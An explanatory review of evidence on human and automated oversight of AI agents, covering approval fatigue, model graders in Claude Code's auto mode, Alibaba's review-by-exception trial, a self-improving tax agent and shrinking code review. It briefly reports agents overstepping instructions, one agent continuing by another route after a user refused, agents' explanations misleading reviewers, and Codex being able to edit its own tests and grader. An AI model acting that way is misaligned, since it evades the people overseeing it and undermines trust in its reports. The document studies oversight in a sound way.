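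| Reviewer's catch rate | Errors left after flagged review | Errors left after full review |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (the example) | 44 | 20 |
| 39% (hidden defects in code) | 73 | 61 |
| 13.6% (dangerous commands) | 90 | 86 |

*The example with 1,000 outputs, recalculated with measured catch rates.*

If reading everything makes people less careful, reviewing only flagged outputs can leave fewer errors, provided the flagged outputs contain most of the errors. In that case, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors in 150 flagged outputs leaves fewer errors than one who reads every output and catches 39%.

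A person can catch a small share of errors without being careless. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), the human caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the specialist agents' errors in three experiments. Other agents caught some of the rest first, and the human often found problems that needed scientific judgement.

### Approval fatigue

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of these requests, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users review carelessly. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, so they do object when a request gives them something to think about.

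The planted-command test provides more direct evidence of fatigue. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Testers who reached 50 requests may have differed from the others, but the planted commands were the same kind of test throughout.

Anthropic compared the testers with its auto mode, in which a model grader examines risky actions and blocks those that look dangerous or unauthorised. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused only six of the commands it missed, so adding their reviews would have raised the total to 943.

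Anthropic ran this study on its own product, and the testers worked in a test environment where their mistakes could do them no harm. Developers may be more careful with their own files. The grader also performs worse on real cases. In the earlier article, Anthropic reports that the grader missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, and advises against using it in place of careful human review for critical systems. In August, the company made auto mode the default for individual and team plans. In this mode, a person is involved only if the grader blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, or if Claude asks.

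Fatigue also leads people to turn the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of them, actions went ahead without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what is in the script.

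Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent either. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route.

### When the agent describes its own work

A reviewer who has no time to read everything may rely on the agent's summary, which lets the agent influence the verdict on its own work. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) warns that an agent can attach a calm explanation to a dangerous command. It recommends that the approval request show the harness's own warning above the agent's explanation.

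Anthropic's auto mode hides the agent's explanations from the model grader, which receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. When Anthropic also gave the grader the agent's messages and the results of its actions, the grader did worse on the 52 real cases. This is some evidence that an agent's account can mislead a reviewer, although the longer text may also have been harder to read. The reviewer was also a model, so the result may not apply to people.

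Material from an agent can also help human reviewers. In the X-ray experiments, the human often spotted problems in charts that one of the agents drew. A chart of the measurements is more useful to a reviewer than a statement that the analysis went well, because the reviewer can check the chart.

### Whether agents erode the skills that oversight needs

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that these failures get worse over time. They start from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation", which observed that the more work a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is when it fails. People who supervise agents do less of the work themselves, lose touch with its details and start to approve by habit. If developers then train agents on approvals as a sign of success, the agents learn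 to produce work that is easy to approve, which encourages even less scrutiny.

The first part of the argument has some support. Skill matters, since advanced programmers caught far more defects than beginners in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. Evidence that using agents reduces that skill is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on older kinds of automation, self-reports and an early study of brain activity during essay writing. The drop in refusals during long sessions is fatigue, which a break might cure, rather than a loss of skill. Testing whether agents reduce skill would require following the same reviewers for months and checking how well they review without an agent.

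One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for someone to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that a person has to follow as they happen. Another objection is that better tools and clearer records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that tools help but doubt that tools are enough, because a tired reviewer won't read a better record closely either.

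They propose remedies for both developers and employers:

- Reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the agent's.
- The agent presents a finished unit of work for review instead of asking about each step.
- Employers plant known errors, called canaries, to check whether reviewers are still paying attention.
- Reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the work without AI.
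- The person who approves the work doesn't benefit from its approval.

They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may dislike designs that make them think harder.

Their paper doesn't test the remedies, and there are few other tests. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tried a new way of displaying a browser agent's steps. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final answers were not meaningfully more accurate.

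The closest evidence on canaries comes from Dissanayake and colleagues, who included tasks where the agent's code visibly failed its checks. Participants resolved 50% of the hidden defects that came immediately after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, and visible failures made no difference over the whole session. If the pattern is real, an obvious error makes people more careful for about one task, so employers would have to plant canaries very often to keep reviewers alert.

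## What deployments show about checks and human review

Companies that deploy AI agents seldom keep a control group that works without them. Deployments can therefore show whether a combination of agents, checks and people can work at scale, but rarely how much the checks contributed.

### Common practice

Interviews with 20 teams and a survey covering 86 deployed systems, both from 2025, give some idea of how teams limit and check their agents. Of the 60 people who answered a question about how far their agent could go alone, 68% said it ran at most ten steps before a person stepped in, including 47% who said fewer than five. Of the 31 who answered a question about evaluation, 74% relied on people to judge the output, 52% used model graders and 42% used fixed rules (they could name more than one method). With so few answers, the 74% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

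All the interviewed teams that used a model grader also had people review some of the output. The grader scored its confidence in each answer, low-scoring answers went to experts, and the team read a random sample of the others. This combines a confidence threshold with a spot audit. Teams rely on people partly because many agents get no quick signal when they are wrong. For example, an insurance agent's mistake may only show up later, as a financial loss or a delayed approval for a patient. The interview answers don't include error rates with and without review, so we can't judge from them how well the arrangement works.

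*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a more recent survey of 140 VentureBeat readers and panel members, conducted in August 2026. Among respondents whose organisations run autonomous agents, 32% said they already let some low-risk changes go live on automated checks alone, and another 24% were working towards it. The share expecting to keep human approval was 42%, up from 20% in July.

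Companies probably didn't change their minds this much in a month. The two surveys reached separate, self-selected groups. Reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools also rose from 31% to 59% between the surveys, which looks more like a difference in respondents than a change in practice. Willingness to skip human approval also fell among people with the final say over AI purchases, from 88% to 61%, but these were different people in each survey too.

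In the August survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents before release reported that at least one agent or AI feature had passed internal tests and then failed in front of customers in the past year. This figure is only weak evidence of how often tests give a false pass, because it counts an organisation with one such failure in a thousand releases the same as an organisation with one in two.

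### Review by exception at Alibaba

Alibaba tested review by exception on real customers of its shopping site Taobao in August 2024. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* describes the experiment, which covered 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba used employee IDs to randomly assign 345 workers to a control group, who answered every chat themselves. The other 302 supervised an AI agent on some chats and handled the rest as before.

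The agent took only chats about standard problems with a set procedure, such as common payment questions. Eligible chats made up 5.8% of the total. Workers could watch the agent's chats on a separate screen, but they handled about three chats at a time and couldn't follow everything. Two programs therefore monitored the chats, one for wording that suggested frustration or doubt and the other for requests that went beyond the agent's procedures. When either program flagged a chat, the worker took over and finished it. Workers could also take over without a flag.

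The researchers compared how each group's results changed between the two weeks before the agent arrived and the 17 days after.

| Chats | Duration | Customer rating, out of 5 | Customers who came back within a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible for the agent | −15% | −0.41 | +2.3 points (unclear) |
| All other chats | −2% | +0.09 | +0.2 points (unclear) |
| All chats | −3% | +0.06 (unclear) | +0.3 points (unclear) |

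*Effect of giving workers the agent. "Unclear" marks differences that could easily be chance. Durations are converted from the logarithmic estimates in the paper.*

Customers with eligible chats got faster service but were less satisfied with it. It is unclear whether the agent solved their problems as often. The 95% interval for the change in repeat contacts runs from a drop of about half a point to a rise of five points, and when the researchers analysed the data by hour instead of by day, they found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points.

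Ratings on the other chats were higher because workers who had the agent gave more attention to customers who needed a person, not because of the checks. They switched away from these chats less often and spent about six seconds less away from each one. Because these chats were 94% of the total, a small improvement in their ratings offset the lower ratings on the agent's chats.

Random assignment makes these results good evidence of how the agent, the flags and the workers together compare with people working alone. But no group had the agent without human intervention, so the experiment can't show what the interventions added. It also can't show whether the flags picked the right chats, because no group reviewed chats picked at random.

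### Which rescues worked

To study the interventions, the researchers sorted 11,069 of the agent's chats by whether and how they had reached a person. They paired each with a chat that a control worker had handled from the start, matching on the type of problem, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, and the histories of the customer and the worker.

| How the chat reached a person | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Rating | Repeat contacts |
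|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag for a technical problem | 44% | +21% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Flag for frustration | 9% | +50% | −0.93 | +6.0 points |
| Worker stepped in | 12% | +10% | −0.52 | −3.2 points (unclear) |
| It didn't | 35% | −48% | −0.86 | no clear change |

*Compared with similar chats that people handled from the start. The paper gives the logarithmic estimates as percentages, so its figures differ, most of all in the last row (−64.6%).*

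When a person took over because the agent had reached a technical limit, customers waited longer but were as satisfied as those who had dealt with a person throughout, and they didn't come back more often. When a person took over because the chat was flagged for frustration, every measure was worse than in the matched human chats.

The researchers attribute the difference mainly to timing. Frustration flags tended to come late in a chat, after the customer had become annoyed, while technical flags and workers' own interventions came earlier. Workers also seem to have tried less hard with frustrated customers. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after a frustration flag, compared with 10.0 after a technical one, and a model rated them proactive in 44% of cases, compared with 57%. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, says in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic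 AI Systems Struggle* that workers put in less effort because they know how hard it is to win back an unhappy customer.

That may be right, but the comparison is biased against the late rescues. Every chat in the frustration group had a customer who became frustrated, while the matched human chats only had to start the same way, and many presumably went well. The frustration group would have lower ratings even if the workers had rescued those chats as well as anyone could. The workers' own interventions could also look more effective than they were, because workers chose which chats to take over and may have preferred the ones they thought they could save. Alibaba could have tested the effect of timing by making the frustration flag more sensitive for a random half of the chats.

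More than a third of the agent's chats never reached a person. They took about half as long as the matched human chats, and customers came back no more often, but ratings were 0.86 points lower. That is nearly as bad as in the frustration group, even though these are the chats in which nothing set off an alarm. By these estimates, they account for roughly two thirds of the total drop in ratings on the agent's chats. The researchers suspect that customers disliked the agent's way of communicating, since it seems to have solved their problems about as often. A manager who read only the escalated chats would have missed most of this dissatisfaction. (Only about one customer in six left a rating, so the size of the drop is less certain than the table suggests.)

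The agent ran on a model from 2024. Newer models probably hit technical limits less often and write better replies, so the sizes of these effects are a poor guide to what an agent would do now. Late flags may remain a problem for longer, because a program that detects frustration from a customer's wording can only react once the customer has expressed it.

### How accountants' corrections changed an agent

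Alibaba's workers rescued individual chats, but the experiment did not involve feeding those rescues back into the agent. OpenAI and Thrive Holdings designed Tax AI, an agent that drafts US income tax returns, to use corrections as feedback. They built it for Crete, a network of more than 30 accounting firms, and it processed 7,000 returns in the 2026 tax season. *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) follows one kind of error through the system. The error concerns rental income, where the return must state how many days the owner rented out the property at a fair price.

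1. The agent reads the client's notes, emails and spreadsheets and drafts the return, but misses the number of days.
2. An accountant fills in the number and files the return.
3. The system compares the draft with the filed return, field by field, and records both values.
4. It groups similar differences. Some of these aren't errors, since an accountant may have a personal preference or the tax software may have carried a value over from last year. People help to sort these from real failures.
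5. If accountants keep correcting the same field, the cases become a test set with the clients' documents and the expected values.
6. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, looks for the cause and changes the code. It then runs the new test set, along with broader tests of things that already worked.
7. Codex submits the change to an engineer, who decides whether to ship it.

If the evidence is ambiguous, the case goes back to the product team instead.

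Codex can read the clients' documents, the draft and the filed return but can't change them, which protects the evidence. However, it can edit the tests and the grader, and Srinivasan and colleagues list refining the grader among the possible fixes. A grader that counts an accountant's preference as an error does need correcting. But because Codex can edit the tests and the grader, a passing test is only a self-check here, and the external check is the engineer's review.

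At launch, a quarter of the returns had at least 75% of their fields correct. Six weeks later, 86% did. A return that only just reaches this mark still has a quarter of its fields wrong or missing, so accountants had plenty left to do. They saved about a third of their preparation time. (One senior accountant went from 180 hours to 15, which is clearly not typical.)

Nobody ran Tax AI without the corrections, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from them. Guo and colleagues could make that comparison by removing the gate from their game-playing agents. Engineers were working on Tax AI throughout. Support for rental properties alone took about six weeks and a lot of engineering oversight to reach 90% precision and recall, meaning that about 90% of the values it extracted were right and it found about 90% of those it should have. The returns also shifted from simple wage statements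 to partnership income and rental schedules. Harder returns would normally lower the score, so this shift probably hides some of the improvement.

Measured accuracy also depends partly on how carefully accountants check the drafts. The filed return serves as the answer key, so if an accountant overlooks a wrong number, the system counts it as correct. Suppose 10% of the fields in a draft are wrong and accountants notice half of them. Measured accuracy is then 95% instead of 90%. If accountants came to trust the agent more over the season and checked less, measured accuracy would rise even if the drafts were no better.

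In the Tax AI deployment, accountants reviewed the returns and approved the final filings. This was not review by exception, so the results don't show what would have happened if the accountants had read only flagged returns. The system was selective at a later stage, where only repeated, confirmed failures became tasks for Codex. This saves engineers from investigating every correction, but the accountants still have to find the errors.

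### When code arrives faster than people can read it

Accountants could still review every return, but in software the amount of work to review has grown much faster than the number of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

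| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an automated reviewer checked | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer doubled, but AI may not have caused the whole increase. A study by He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and used coworkers' output in the same months to account for changes that affected everyone. By this comparison, developers' own use of AI raised their output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once in early 2026, possibly because models improved. Developers don't seem to have inflated their numbers by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request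 grew from 35 to 61 lines.

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because it had more developers, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026, and the number that got no human review rose from about 11 to about 99. People were still reviewing more than before, as the number of pull requests that drew a written comment rose from about 39 to 65.

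If unread code were much worse, one might expect the company to undo more of it. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly instead. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is a reasonable reading but a limited one, for several reasons:

- Somebody has to notice a fault before they can reverse the change, and fewer people were reading the code.
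- Developers may repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 2.1 times for new features. The data don't show whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones, although developers were not especially likely to submit a bug fix in the two weeks after an AI-written change.
- Some problems, such as code that is hard to maintain, take longer to appear than the study lasted.

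The result also can't show that automated reviewers did the job as well as people, because the whole company got them at about the same time and no group of developers kept full human review. Most of the unread changes may have been safe without a human reviewer, and skipping such changes would be sensible under the cost rule for review. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review and keeping track of the code that people no longer read.

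Open-source projects show a similar but less clear-cut pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 points lower for those with signs of AI use, but weighting the data by contributor removed the gap. This suggests the gap has more to do with who uses AI most than with how reviewers treat AI-written code. For the most heavily automated contributors, whom the study calls fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without an explicit review. Among these pull requests, contributors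 with little previous ownership of the code got approval faster than core members did, the reverse of the pattern for human-only work.

Reviewers have changed how they work in response to AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 reviewers ranked eight activities by time spent. Running the code ranked about one place higher when AI had written it, and writing feedback ranked lower. The rankings are self-reported, but the change makes sense because running code provides evidence that doesn't depend on how convincing the code looks. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of developers used AI to understand changes or guide their review. Only 13% used it to decide which pull requests most needed their attention, so few of these developers used AI for the kind of selection that review by exception requires.

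### Whether review is the bottleneck

If agents write code quickly and people review it slowly, review should limit how much software gets finished. The company that He and colleagues studied provides some direct evidence of a queue. Among pull requests that drew a written human comment, nine in ten used to finish within about 63 hours. At the peak this took 114 hours, and in 2026 it still took about 73. AI-written changes also spent about 20% longer between the first human review and the merge than other changes of the same size by the same author in the same month. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so the extra time probably wasn't spent on rework. (AI-written changes may also be harder to understand, which would slow reviewers down even with no queue.)

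Yet the company's output doubled, because managers let more code changes skip human review.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for bottlenecks on a larger scale. They matched more than 100,000 GitHub developers who had adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier, and compared their output at several stages. Across three generations of tools, commits (saved sets of changes) rose by as much as 180% and releases (versions published for users) by 30%.

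| Output per developer | Autocomplete | Agents that work alongside a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

*Effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, from Demirer and colleagues.*

The two headline figures aren't quite comparable. The 180% combines the effects of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone. The agents that work alone contribute 34 points to the 180% but nothing to the 30%, because they can't publish a release themselves. Without them, the figures are about 145% and 30%, which is still a large gap.

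Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human work at later stages, including review. Review appears to explain only part of it. The third row of the table counts pull requests when a developer opens them, before any review. With autocomplete, the effect had already shrunk to 11% by then and was 10% for releases, so review could explain almost none of the drop. With agents, about half of the drop between commits and releases came before the pull request and half came after, when review could have contributed. The rows also cover different sets of developers, since the estimate for releases includes only those who had made a release in the weeks before adoption.

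Several other things could hold back releases:

- A project that publishes a new version every month will still publish twelve a year if each contains twice as much. The number of releases would then miss the growth in their content.
- AI tools write longer code, which inflates the number of lines without adding anything useful. Demirer and colleagues point out that this can't explain the drop at later stages, and that commits did not get smaller.
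- Someone still has to decide what to build, test it with users and get it ready for release. These tasks take human time even if nobody reviews the code.
- Many of the developers contribute to open-source projects only now and then, and some probably work alone, with no reviewer to wait for.

The size of the gap also depends partly on the method. People tend to adopt a new tool when they are about to do a lot of work, which would make any tool look effective. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two non-AI tools. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect, while Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any machine, was associated with 23% more commits. Some of that increase may be a real benefit of Docker, so 23% is an upper estimate of the bias. Even if all of it were bias, most of the 109% would remain.

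Demirer and colleagues also fitted a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25. A value of zero would mean that they are needed in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, while a value above 1 would mean that extra code can largely make up for missing human effort. So 0.25 implies that more code adds little without more human work. But the model assumes that human effort limits each stage, and its two parameters were chosen to fit the pattern for autocomplete. The researchers call the result suggestive and don't measure review time.

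The number of new apps rose in several of the four marketplaces examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. Review can't explain this, since the apps had already been released. Either the additional apps weren't very good or people hadn't found them yet, and faster review would not fix either problem.

The other evidence on review also leaves the direction of cause uncertain. *Level Up!* found that teams with more pull requests were more likely to use AI for reviewing. Interviews suggested that the volume had led teams to use AI review, rather than AI review having made the volume harder to manage.

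### Trials that change the review

In social science research, *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) comes close to varying only the human review. It compares two versions of a research system that used the same model, one that stopped for human approval between stages and one that ran straight through. The version with human approval did substantially better. However, it also used fixed programs to prepare data and run the statistics, while the other version had the model write its own code for those steps. The fixed programs may have prevented many errors before a person saw them, so the difference can't be credited to the human decisions alone.

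Meta ran randomised trials within its code review process in late 2024. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a tool that reads a reviewer's comment and drafts a fix for the author. In the first trial, some code changes had these drafts and others didn't. Reviewers spent 5.5% longer looking at changes when the drafts were visible, although the tool was meant to save authors time without involving reviewers. Meta then collapsed the drafts for reviewers but still showed them to authors, and the slowdown disappeared.

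This is good evidence that adding material to a reviewer's screen makes reviews take longer, even when nobody asks the reviewer to check it. But the trial didn't measure how many faults reviewers caught, so the extra 5.5% could have been wasted or could have improved the reviews. Anthropic's test with planted commands did measure what reviewers caught, but the testers weren't working on their own code.

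A company like the one He and colleagues studied is well placed to fill this gap, because it already lets about a third of its changes through without a human reader. It could randomly assign the changes it considers low-risk to either a full review or none, and later have someone search both groups for faults in the same way. It would then learn how many faults its reviewers prevent and how much reviewing it takes to catch each one.
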